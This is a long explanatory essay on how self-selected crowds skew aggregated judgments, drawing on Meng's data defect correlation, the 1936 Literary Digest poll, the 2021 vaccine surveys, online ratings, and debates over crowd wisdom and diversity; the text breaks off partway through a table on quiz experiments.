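# Self-selected crowds: how the people who volunteer judgments skew the result

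## How far can a crowd of volunteers mislead?

A self-selected crowd is a group of people who decide for themselves whether to give a judgment. Examples include shoppers who leave stars under a product, traders on an election betting market, users who press a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer, and members of the public who try to make an AI system misbehave and report what they find. Somebody combines their judgments into a single signal, such as an average rating, a market price or a list of faults, and other people act on it. But those who take part usually differ from those who don't, and this difference can skew the signal by a wide margin, even when the crowd is very large and everyone in it is honest.

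Self-selection involves four choices. First, people choose whether to join. Only some drivers buy a particular car, and only some citizens open a betting account. Second, those who join choose whether to give a judgment, and most don't. Third, those who do give one choose which items to judge, which is why one film gets ten thousand ratings and another gets six. Fourth, they choose how much weight their judgment carries, through the size of a bet or the number of reviews they post.

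Whether self-selection does harm depends on what the combined judgments should measure. They may be used to predict a fact that a later event settles, like the winner of an election, or to estimate a population's preferences, like the share of all users who like a product. They may also be used to find a system's failures, as when a software company invites outsiders to look for bugs. A crowd of specialists could be excellent at answering a question of fact but useless for finding out what the general public wants.

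How far a crowd can mislead also depends on the combining rule, the method that turns many judgments into one signal. There are four common rules. An average counts every judgment, so any skew in the crowd also skews the result. A vote shows only which side is larger, so a skew does no damage unless it flips the majority. A market price gives more weight to people who stake more money, so a few well-informed traders can in principle outweigh a thousand enthusiasts with small stakes. A pooled list needs only one person to find each item. If the items are faults, duplicate reports do no harm, but the list misses any fault that only people who didn't volunteer would have found. The mathematics is simplest for averages.

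### The arithmetic of turning up

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 60% are satisfied, and the company asks all of them for their opinion. People with a complaint have more reason to write, so 3% of the dissatisfied users reply and only 1% of the satisfied ones. The company receives 12,000 replies from the 400,000 dissatisfied users and 6,000 from the 600,000 satisfied ones. Only 33% of the replies express satisfaction, compared with 60% of all users, even though everyone answered honestly and the company counted correctly.

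A short derivation gives the size of the error in general. Give each person in the population two numbers. G is the judgment, here 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied. R is 1 if the person replies and 0 if not. The volunteers' average is the sum of R × G over everybody, divided by the sum of R. Dividing the top and bottom by the size of the population turns both sums into population averages:

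volunteers' average = mean(R × G) ÷ mean(R)

Now subtract the population's average, mean(G), and put everything over the same denominator:

volunteers' average − population's average = [mean(R × G) − mean(R) × mean(G)] ÷ mean(R)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The denominator, mean(R), is the response rate, or the share of the group that gives a judgment. So the error equals the covariance of taking part with the judgment, divided by the response rate. In the example, mean(R × G) is 0.006, because 6,000 people in a million are both satisfied and on record. The response rate is 0.018, so the covariance is 0.006 − 0.018 × 0.6 = −0.0048. Dividing that by 0.018 gives −0.267, which is the drop from 60% to 33%.

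A low response rate does not by itself bias a survey. If satisfied and dissatisfied users both replied at 1%, the covariance would be zero and the 10,000 replies would show 60%. A low rate matters because the error is the covariance divided by the response rate, so even a tiny covariance can produce a large error.

The same formula applies when some people's judgments count more than others'. If R is the number of times a person's judgment counts, the error is the covariance of R with the judgment, divided by the average of R. For example, if 1% of each group replies, but each dissatisfied user posts three ratings and each satisfied user posts one, the site holds 12,000 bad ratings and 6,000 good ones. It shows 33% again, even though both groups replied at the same rate.

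All this measures how far the volunteers' judgments differ from those of their population. That difference is the whole error when the goal is to learn what the population prefers. On a question of fact, though, the population can be wrong too, and the volunteers may be more accurate than the whole population if the people who know something about the question are the ones who volunteer.

### What a correlation of 0.07 costs

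The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the covariance formula so that its parts have separate meanings:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that replies, and σ, the standard deviation of the judgments, measures how much people disagree. If everyone agreed, a single reply would be enough. ρ (rho) is the correlation between replying and the judgment, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is zero when people's opinions are unrelated to whether they reply, and its sign gives the direction of the skew. The identity is exact however the replies were collected, as long as they truly report what people think.

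In the example, f is 0.018, so the middle term is 7.39. The standard deviation is 0.49 and the correlation is −0.0737, so the three multiply to −0.267, as before. The correlation should be compared with the one that chance alone produces in a random sample, which is typically about 1 ÷ √(N − 1) for a population of N people, or 0.001 for a million. The volunteers' correlation is about 74 times as large, so their average misses the truth by about 74 times the standard error of a random sample of 18,000, even though most researchers would consider a correlation of 0.07 negligible.

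Meng also turns the error into an effective sample size: the number of people in a random sample that would be equally inaccurate. It is approximately

f ÷ (1 − f) × 1 ÷ ρ²

which for the 18,000 replies gives 3.4. Three people picked blindly from the million would typically miss the true 60% by some 28 points, and the 18,000 volunteers miss it by 27. The company could have telephoned three customers at random and known about as much.

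Real elections provide milder examples. Meng imagined pooling all the polls from the last stretch of the 2016 US presidential race, which might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. If Donald Trump's supporters replied at a rate of 0.95% and everyone else at 1.05%, the correlation between supporting Trump and replying would be −0.005, and the 2.3 million replies would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The true margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, while the usual formula would give 0.06. Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 when he compared a large online election survey with the official results, state by state. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeated the comparison for 2024 and found about −0.0044 for Trump among all respondents, or −0.0030 after correcting for who actually voted. For Kamala Harris,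 the figures were roughly zero and +0.0013. Trump voters' reluctance to answer seems fairly stable, at least in surveys of this kind.

### Why more volunteers do not cure it

More volunteers could mean more replies from the same population. Suppose the company sends reminders until 30% of its satisfied users and 90% of its dissatisfied ones have replied. It now has 540,000 replies, from more than half of its users, and 33% of the replies express satisfaction. The average depends on the ratio between the two reply rates, which the reminders did not change. In terms of the identity, the middle term shrank as f rose, but the correlation strengthened from −0.07 to −0.59 and cancelled the reduction. The error starts to fall only when the reply rate of satisfied users begins to catch up with that of dissatisfied users.

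More volunteers could also come from a larger population. With ten million users and the original reply rates, there would be 180,000 replies and the result would again be 33%, but it would appear more precise. A random sample of that size would be more accurate than one of 18,000, so the volunteers' error would rise from 74 standard errors to about 233. Under what Meng calls the law of large populations, the error relative to random sampling grows with the square root of the population if the correlation stays fixed. The 2024 poll fits this pattern, since the error in Trump's share, measured this way, rose with the size of the state's electorate.

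An analyst who applies the textbook formula to the 18,000 replies will report 33%, give or take 0.7 points. With 540,000 replies, the margin is 0.13 points. More replies narrow the interval around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A small biased sample has a wide margin of error, so the true value has some chance of falling inside it.

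Size still helps. Meng began with a colleague's question about whether to put more trust in a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or a set of records that covers 80% of the population but wasn't randomly selected. By the identity, the records are more accurate as long as their correlation is less than about 26 times the survey's. If they cover only half the population, that limit falls to about 13 times. Very high coverage can therefore make up for a much larger correlation, but volunteer crowds rarely come anywhere near such coverage.

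Nobody can find the correlation by studying the replies. Everyone in the data replied, so the data contain no direct information about how repliers differ from the rest. Finding it requires the true answer from another source, such as an election or government records, and that answer comes too late to prevent the harm. Star ratings have no such source. Meng adds that nobody has yet worked out a general counterpart of the data defect correlation for quantities other than averages, so prices and pooled lists need separate arguments.

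### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The most famous failure of a volunteer crowd is the 1936 presidential poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly whose postcard polls had picked the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. The magazine mailed about ten million ballots, mostly to names from telephone directories and car registrations, and the rest to names from club rosters, voter rolls and similar lists. Nearly 2.4 million ballots came back, or about 24%. The final report, reproduced on the history site History Matters, gave 1,293,669 votes to Alf Landon, the Republican challenger, and 972,897 to President Franklin Roosevelt. The editors stressed that the figures were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted".

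Roosevelt won in a landslide, with 62.5% of the votes for the two main candidates. The poll had given him 42.9%, which was 19.6 points too low. (Some accounts give Landon 54% in the poll rather than 57% because they include minor candidates in the total.) By Meng's formula, an error that large means the 2.3 million postcards for the two men were about as accurate as a random sample of six voters.

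The cause of the poll's error is still disputed, and Lusinchi (2012) traces the argument in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*. George Gallup, whose new polling institute had just outdone the magazine, blamed the mailing list. He reasoned that during the Depression, telephones and cars belonged to the better-off, who voted Republican. That explanation is still in textbooks. In 1976 Maurice Bryson called it a myth and blamed voluntary response instead, but he had no data.

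In May 1937 Gallup's institute, at the request of a student, Don Cahalan, asked a national sample whether they had received a *Literary Digest* ballot, whether they had returned it, and how they had voted. Peverill Squire used these answers in 1988 to attribute about 11 points of the poll's error to the mailing list and 7 to nonresponse. Lusinchi adjusted the same answers to match the known election result and return rate, and attributed 5.9 points to the list and 13.7 to nonresponse. In the adjusted data, Roosevelt was favoured by 42.9% of those who returned the ballot and 60.9% of those who didn't. His support among all recipients was 56.6%, so the magazine would have named the right winner if everyone had replied.

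Nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their cards, compared with only about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Wealth doesn't account for the gap, because among people who owned both a car and a telephone, 34.5% of Landon's supporters replied and only 16.9% of Roosevelt's did. Lusinchi thinks opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal used the poll to vent their anger, which is plausible, though the survey had no question about why people had replied.

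The exact split is uncertain, but the claim that the list alone caused the poll to fail looks untenable. The 1937 sample was poor by modern standards. Interviewers filled quotas largely as they saw fit, and 64% of the recipients claimed to have returned a ballot when the true figure was 24%. The adjustment for people who had not replied is the shakiest step, since Lusinchi had no outside figure for their votes and borrowed the correction from those who had replied. Without that correction, however, the whole list comes out at about 61% for Roosevelt, so even less of the error can be attributed to the list.

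The magazine's fine record before 1936 also hid a skew toward Republicans. Chance, Kerr and Palmer's *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll* compares the four polls from 1924 on with the official returns. Averaged over the states, the *Digest* overstated the Republican share by 4.9 points in 1924, 7.3 in 1928, 0.3 in 1932 and 17.4 in 1936. In 1928 it overstated that share in every state. Republicans won easily in 1924 and 1928, so the skew only exaggerated their lead. The editors had been judging the polls by whether they picked the winner, a test that can't detect errors in the winner's favor.

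### The vaccine surveys of 2021

In the spring of 2021, two very large American surveys run by competent people went wrong in much the same way as the *Digest* poll had in the 1930s. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys that asked adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, and checked each against the count of first doses kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

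| Survey | How it found people | Typical size | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations to a random sample of active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with known contact details | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Standing panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

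The smallest survey did best by far. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and had almost no chance of containing the CDC figure. In April 2021 its 250,000 weekly replies had an effective sample size of less than 10. The CDC's count may be off by several percent, but a 5% error in that count would still leave the Facebook survey off by between 14 and 20 percentage points.

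All three surveys began with a random draw, so none was a pure volunteer poll. People then selected themselves by deciding whether to reply, and the Facebook survey could reach only those who had chosen to have an account. Graduates were overrepresented as a result. People who had not gone beyond high school made up 21% of the Facebook survey, even after its adjustments, and 39% of the adult population. Black and Asian adults had only about half their share of the population. In the Household Pulse's replies, Black adults and people without a four-year degree reported lower vaccination rates than white adults and graduates did, so having too few of them pushed the estimate up. (Asian adults were vaccinated about as often as white adults.) Education and race can't explain the whole error, because the Household Pulse adjusted for both and its estimate was still more than ten points too high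 in late May. Those who replied must also have differed from those who didn't in some way that neither big survey recorded. Bradley and colleagues suggest political party and rural residence, but neither survey asked about party, so this remains a guess.

Another check points to recruitment as a source of the error. When the researchers adjusted one March wave of the small Axios–Ipsos poll only for age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did, it overstated vaccination by 2 percentage points, compared with 11 for Facebook in the same period. Ipsos had sought out people who would not have volunteered on their own, and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. A small sample did not itself make a survey accurate, as two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys the researchers examined also missed the CDC figure.

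Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, answered an earlier draft of this critique in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They conceded the overestimate but said they had built the survey to spot sudden changes and to compare places. A steady bias cancels out when one week is subtracted from the next, or one state from another. On 27 March the survey ranked the states poorly by vaccination rate, but the states hardly differed yet, and Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do equally well. By early May the survey's ranking agreed closely with the CDC's, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. To match the survey's rankings that summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people, although fewer than ten would have been enough to match its estimate of the overall vaccination rate.

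This defence is convincing for rankings, and the critics' own figures for May show nearly the same agreement. It is much weaker for trends. The survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign as well as its level. Reinhart and Tibshirani report high correlations over time within each state, but the share of people with a first dose could only go up, and any two rising lines will correlate well. They also object to the measure itself, because Meng's identity assumes true answers and some people may have claimed a vaccination they never had. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation they calculate includes the effect of such misreporting, so one cannot attribute all 17 points to who replied.

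### The two peaks of product ratings

There is no true figure for the quality of a novel or a record, as there is for an election result or a vaccination rate, so researchers have to look for self-selection in the distribution of ratings. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected more than four million Amazon reviews of some 80,000 books, DVDs and videos in 2005. The average rating was about four stars in each category. Five-star reviews dominated, one-star reviews formed a second, lower peak, and few ratings fell in between, so a chart of them resembles a letter J. A statistical test rejected a single peak for 90% of products with at least 20 reviews. A three-star average on Amazon therefore usually combined ratings from people who loved the product and people who hated it, and seldom meant that buyers found it middling.

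Hu and colleagues tested whether extreme ratings on Amazon reflect divided tastes. They gave a music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, to 66 students and asked all of them to rate it on a site that looked like Amazon's. The 60 who did gave it an average of 3.12 stars. Their ratings formed a single peak, and fewer than 10% chose one star or five. On Amazon, the same CD averaged 3.54 stars, and more than 60% of its reviewers gave it one star or five.

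Hu and colleagues explain the difference by self-selection at two points. First, people buy what they expect to like, so most of those who would have disliked the CD never buy or review it. This raises the average, an effect they call purchasing bias. Second, buyers who loved or hated the CD review it more often than those who were indifferent, so there are too few middling ratings. This under-reporting bias doesn't necessarily change the average. If opinion is symmetrical and people at both ends are equally keen to write, the covariance between writing and rating is zero, even though writing depends heavily on what people think. The ratings still badly misrepresent how people disagree.

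Their mathematical model combines the choice to buy with the choice to write a review. A person buys if the product's value to them exceeds its price, and writes a review only if that value is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. The reviewers' average then equals the true average only if the silent buyers between the thresholds are just favourable enough that leaving them out offsets leaving out the non-buyers, and nothing in the market moves the thresholds toward that balance.

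The experiment is weak support for such a general claim. It used one CD and sixty students, none of whom had bought it. It changed who acquired the product and who reviewed it at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Students required to rate a free CD may also have given it three stars out of indifference. The evidence for the lopsided distribution of ratings is stronger. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2018) gathered over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms for *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*. Many were again extreme, and most were positive.

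Purchasing bias is an error only if the goal is to estimate a product's value to consumers in general, including those who didn't buy it. Hu and colleagues have that goal. But a fan wondering about a singer's new record will find the opinions of other likely buyers more useful. For that fan, buyers are the right population, and the only people missing are the buyers who didn't write reviews.

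## When is a crowd more accurate than its members?

In 1906, visitors to a livestock fair in Plymouth, England, paid sixpence each to guess the weight of an ox once a butcher had dressed it. The statistician Francis Galton later collected 787 of their tickets. The average guess was within about a pound of the true weight, roughly 1,198 pounds, though many individual guesses were far off. The guessers had selected themselves and did not represent the British public, but that need not matter on a question of fact. The covariance formula gives the gap between volunteers and their population, while a crowd's accuracy about an ox's weight depends on how its members' errors combine.

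### What averaging guarantees

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, made popular an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

The crowd's error is the distance between the average guess and the truth. The variance, which is Page's measure of diversity, is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. Suppose three people guess 40, 50 and 90, and the truth is 55. Their average is 60, so the crowd is off by 5 and its squared error is 25. The individuals are off by 15, 5 and 35, and the squares of those errors average 491.7. The guesses are 20, 10 and 30 away from 60, which gives a variance of 466.7. Subtracting the variance from the individuals' average squared error gives 25, the crowd's squared error.

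The identity holds for any set of guesses, even if people copied one another, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes. Since a variance can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. But according to *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), this does not imply that the crowd beats most individuals. In the example, the person who guessed 50 did as well as the crowd. If the guesses had been 54, 56 and 90, two of the three people would have been off by 1, while the crowd would have been off by nearly 12.

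Each new guess changes both terms on the right-hand side, so adding diversity does not necessarily reduce the crowd's error, despite the minus sign. The table shows what happens when a fourth person joins the original three.

| Guesses (truth: 55) | Crowd's average | Crowd's squared error | Average individual squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 90 | 60 | 25 | 491.7 | 466.7 |
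| 40, 50, 90 and 40 | 55 | 0 | 425 | 425 |
| 40, 50, 90 and 120 | 75 | 400 | 1,425 | 1,025 |

A newcomer who repeats the guess of 40 lowers the variance and makes the crowd exactly right, while one who guesses 120 more than doubles the variance and leaves the crowd off by 20. Any fourth guess between 20 and 60 would help. The newcomer has to offset the crowd's error without overshooting too far, and nobody can tell who will do that until the true value is known.

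*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) quotes a lecture in which Page said that a large collective error requires low diversity. In fact, it requires only that the average individual error be much larger than the variance, as the guess of 120 shows. In a later book, though, Page warned that choosing the most diverse group of students makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate ones.

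### When mistakes point the same way

To predict a crowd's accuracy in advance, one needs to know how its members' errors are related. Suppose each of n judges makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors is nσ² from the judges taken singly, plus n(n − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

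σ² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

As the crowd grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, but r doesn't change. If the errors are independent, r is zero and a hundred judges cut the variance to a hundredth of a single judge's. If r is 0.2, the variance can't fall below 0.2σ², which five independent judges would achieve. With this correlation, ten judges reduce the variance as much as 3.6 independent ones would, a hundred as much as 4.8, and a million as much as slightly fewer than five. In general, a crowd whose errors have correlation r can't reduce the variance more than 1 ÷ r independent judges would.

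Errors become correlated when something influences many judges at once, such as a news story they have all read. The story may push their answers too high on one question and too low on the next, so over a long series of questions these errors can even out. A common bias never does. If every judge tends to overestimate by an amount b, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

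and b² does not depend on n at all. Suppose b is 10 and σ is 20. A single judge then has an expected squared error of 500. An unlimited number of independent judges would bring it down to 100, and an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.2 would bring it down only to 180.

Self-selection can increase both kinds of shared error. People who find a survey through the same forum have probably read the same posts, which raises the correlation between their errors (r). If enthusiasm for a product brings them to the forum, it may also push all their sales forecasts up, which adds to their shared bias (b). Recruiting ten times as many people from that forum reduces only the part of the error that is specific to each person.

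### Majority votes

The classic result for questions with two possible answers is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the votes are independent and each voter is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and in a group of 101 it is right 2% of the time.

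But the votes may not be independent. Suppose all the voters rely on the same newspaper, which is sound on 80% of questions and misleading on the other 20%. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the paper is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading, which again makes each voter right 60% of the time. In a very large crowd, the majority will be right whenever the paper is sound and wrong whenever it is misleading, so the majority's accuracy levels off at 80%.

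Some questions are misleading in themselves. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory experiments in which people could revise their answers after learning what others thought. A tricky question, as distinct from a difficult one, was one that people were likely to answer confidently but wrongly. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, and the nature of the question mattered more than the characteristics of the participants. Voting in sequence also breaks Condorcet's assumption of independence. *Agents seeking long-term access to the wisdom of the crowd* notes that even perfectly rational people stop being independent when they can see earlier choices, because those choices are evidence.

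### Surowiecki's conditions

The journalist James Surowiecki brought these ideas to a wide audience in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), which lists four conditions for a wise crowd. Its members should have diverse opinions, each based on some private information. They should form those opinions independently. They should be decentralised, meaning that they can specialise and draw on local knowledge. There must also be some way to aggregate their judgments.

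In the formula, Surowiecki's conditions of diversity, independence and decentralisation all keep r low, and his fourth, aggregation, is the combining rule. None of the four removes a bias that the members share. Statistical accounts usually add the condition that individuals are right on average. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* gives this as one of two standard assumptions, the other being that errors are uncorrelated (or negatively correlated). A thousand people could meet all four of Surowiecki's conditions and still overestimate together if optimism made each of them volunteer.

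A crowd's estimates don't have to be fully independent, however. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) argues that exchanging estimates can make a crowd more accurate as long as no member has outsized influence, because the people who are furthest off tend to revise the most. In the example with guesses of 40, 50 and 90, suppose the three people learn that their average is 60. If the one who guessed 90 moves halfway, to 75, and the others stay put, the new average is exactly 55. If everyone instead listens to one well-connected person, the group can only be as accurate as that person.

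### Do diverse problem solvers beat the ablest?

Besides estimating, a crowd can search for a solution, with each member starting from the best one found so far. In 2004 Lu Hong and Page published a simulation of such a search and summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

Hong and Page used a problem with 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value, where the goal is to find the highest. Each problem solver is an algorithm with three different step sizes between 1 and 20, in a fixed order. It checks the point ahead by each step in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. The next solver then starts from that point, and the group stops when no solver can improve on the result. From the 6,840 possible solvers, Hong and Page compared the ten that did best on their own with ten chosen at random, and found that the random ten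 did better as a group.

They also proved a theorem that was supposed to explain why. Page later wrote that the claim was "true, just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true", and drew lessons from it for hiring. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. One assumption is that each solver sometimes fails to reach the highest point. Another is that at every other point, at least one solver can move on. The theorem also assumes that no solver moves to a lower point, and that many copies of one solver do no better than a single copy.

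Thompson illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, and together the six always find the best point. If the die is thrown 10,000 times, the fifty best solvers drawn will almost certainly all be copies of the single best one, and they do no better than it does alone. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every distinct solver with a single solver. Its proof requires far more draws than there are distinct solvers, so the theorem has no bearing on how to choose 200 employees from thousands of applicants.

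Thompson also found that the theorem as published is false if two points can have the same value. Romaniega shows that the simple tie-breaking rule Daniel Kuehn proposed in a 2017 reply would not fix this. In Thompson's counterexample, solvers who reach either of two equally good points never find the best one, so a rule for choosing between the two doesn't help. The theorem would hold if we assumed that some solver can improve on every point except the best, but that assumption contains nearly the whole conclusion.

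Thompson reproduced the result of Hong and Page's simulation but disputed their explanation. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing solvers position by position, so that two solvers score 3 if they differ in all three places. In Thompson's run, the random ten scored 131 for diversity and the best ten 120, out of a possible 135. When Thompson built groups with the maximum score, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that randomness, not diversity, had produced the benefit.

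Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019, arguing that the answer depends on how one measures diversity. The lists of solvers in Thompson's article support this. The best ten include one solver with steps 10, 6 and 17 and another with steps 17, 10 and 6. Hong and Page's score counts them as completely different because no position matches, yet they get stuck at the same points. The best ten use only ten of the twenty step sizes, while the random ten use nineteen. The random group therefore had more ways to search, which the score measured poorly.

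Even so, the result is fragile. Singer, Patrick Grim and others found that it depends on how random the landscape is, and that groups of top performers do better when neighbouring points have similar values. Romaniega altered the theorem so that one member of the diverse group makes the solution worse at one point, and members can then deadlock by undoing each other's moves. Under those assumptions, the less diverse group does better.

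What survives is a claim about a particular kind of task. A mixed group can beat a group of the ablest if the ablest get stuck in the same places and everyone can recognise a better solution on seeing it. A search for software faults comes close, because a developer can check each report and throw out the bad ones. Averages are different, since a bad guess stays in and moves the result. (Market prices are not averages and need their own analysis.)

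### Cognitive and demographic diversity

Page's arguments are about cognitive diversity (differences in information and ways of reasoning), though people often take them as arguments for demographic diversity (differences in age, sex, origin or party). In the formula for shared error, r depends only on whether people make the same mistakes, regardless of their demographics.

Demographic diversity can serve as a proxy for cognitive diversity when people who differ in a demographic trait tend to make different errors on the question at hand. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each of two groups and are uncorrelated between them. A large crowd from one group is at most as accurate as 3.3 independent judges, while a crowd drawn equally from both can be as accurate as up to 6.7. If the correlation between the groups is also 0.3, mixing them doesn't improve accuracy. Political party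 probably matters for estimates of unemployment under a particular president, and hardly at all for estimates of an ox's weight.

Self-selection can weaken the link between demographic diversity and differences in people's errors. The men and women who volunteer to test a new programming tool may have had the same training and read the same websites, so their mistakes could be more alike than those of two randomly chosen men. A demographically diverse crowd can therefore still have a high correlation between its members' errors (r). If the goal is to estimate what a population prefers, though, demographic makeup matters whenever preferences differ between groups, however people reason.

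### Groups from a single party

Party should be a good test, because Republicans and Democrats tend to give systematically different answers to factual questions about politics. Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola published two web experiments on this in 2019, with 2,240 participants according to Inverse, a science and technology magazine. They put people in groups of only Republicans or only Democrats and asked questions such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. Participants answered, saw the average of others' answers in their group, and could then revise their own. Theories of polarisation predict that such groups will amplify their members' bias.

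Individual answers became 35% more accurate, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. The answers of the two parties' members also became more similar, although neither side had seen the other's.

The 35% describes individuals, however, and individuals can improve without the crowd's average moving closer to the truth. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the diversity prediction theorem before and after people communicate. The change in average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in variance. If the people who guessed 40, 50 and 90 all switch to 60, their average squared error drops from 491.7 to 25, but the crowd is still off by 5 because its average is still 60. Agreement within each party can also bring Democrats closer to Republicans on average, because it pulls in the extreme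 members on both sides.

Conditions in the 2019 experiments were favourable. Becker told Penn Today that participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group that wants to stir up controversy might behave differently. Participants also saw a plain average and did not have to decide whom to trust. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated agents who care only about accuracy but know little about how reliable their sources are. These agents became polarised because of both the network and a common strategy they used to judge their sources. The damage grew with the size of the network. These are simulations, but they suggest that a one-sided group can go wrong even when its members want to be accurate.

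### Mixed teams on Wikipedia

The best-known evidence for politically mixed crowds comes from people who chose both to take part and what to work on. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017; journal version 2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied the editors of about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor's politics from −1 to +1, inferring the score from how much text the editor had added to articles on American conservatism and on American liberalism. They measured a team's polarisation as the variance of its members' scores. An algorithm from Wikipedia's parent foundation assigned each article to one of six quality classes.

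More polarised teams produced better articles, after adjustment for article length, number of edits, and the number and experience of editors. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles, 2.1 for social issues and 1.8 or 1.9 for science. This pattern is consistent with the idea that party is a proxy for cognitive diversity mainly on subjects where politics is relevant.

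The effect is smaller than the figure of 19 suggests. On a scale from −1 to +1, one unit of variance is the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the model used the variance without rescaling it, a rise of 0.04 would increase the odds of a higher grade by about 12%.

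The articles' discussion pages give some idea of how mixed teams work. The most polarised third of teams discussed a range of topics about 6% narrower than the least polarised third did, and used a vocabulary about 23% more varied. Polarised teams argued more but with less abuse, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, especially those on neutrality and original research. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of Wikipedias in Serbo-Croatian languages, similarly treats the political divisions among editors of the Serbian edition as a strength.

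In a survey of editors, Shi and colleagues' measure of politics had a correlation of only 0.35 with party, based on 28 people. The quality grade depends on features of the text, so a high grade doesn't prove that an article is accurate. The main concern is that the editors chose their own articles. People willing to work with political opponents may simply be better editors, and Shi and colleagues accept that randomly assigned mixed teams might not do better than one-sided ones. They reply that Wikipedia has only one article on each topic, so anyone who wants to influence it has to deal with the other side. That makes extreme self-selection less likely but doesn't rule it out.

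The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Becker, Porter and Centola compared one-party groups before and after an exchange of answers, while Shi and colleagues compared mixed teams with one-sided ones. Suppose the truth is 55, Republicans' answers average 65 and Democrats' answers average 45. Discussion within each party might improve these averages to 62 and 48, but a crowd with equal numbers from each party would have averaged 55 before any discussion. The mixed crowd's accuracy depends on who volunteers. If 80% of the volunteers were Republicans, the average would be 61. The two parties must also err in opposite directions. If their answers averaged 65 and 60, no mixture of the two would average 55.

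## Does it help when people choose which questions to answer?

Self-selection can also make a crowd more accurate, if people who know the answer are more likely to volunteer. Suppose 1,000 people face a question with two possible answers, and 200 of them know the answer while 800 can only guess. If everyone replies, the 200 are right and so are about 400 of the guessers, so about 60% of the crowd is right. If instead half of those who know volunteer but only a tenth of the guessers do, the crowd has 100 informed people and 80 guessers. About 140 of those 180 people are right, or 78%.

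The covariance between taking part and being right is now positive, so the skew makes the crowd more accurate. If votes are independent, the majority of eleven such volunteers would be right 98% of the time, about as often as the majority of 101 people drawn at random. Volunteering weights people by skill without anyone having to measure it, because those who don't know the answer don't vote and so have a weight of zero.

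### Choosing among quiz questions

Stephen Bennett, Aaron Benjamin, Percy Mistry and Mark Steyvers tested in 2018 whether people sort themselves this way, and Bennett's *Metacognitively Wise Crowds* (2020) reports their two experiments in full. The first had 166 online participants and 100 general-knowledge questions with two options each. Half the participants got an easy set and half a hard one. All participants saw the questions in blocks of 20 and rated each question's difficulty. In each half, 39 people then chose five questions to answer from every block, while the other 44 answered five that the researchers had drawn at random.

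The second experiment used only the easy set, with 118 new participants. Some again picked five questions per block, and others could answer as many or as few as they liked.

| Questions and choice | Individuals' answers correct (assigned → chosen) | Correct answers, averaged over questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, pick 25 | 67% → 86% | 67% → 79% | 73% → 82.5% |
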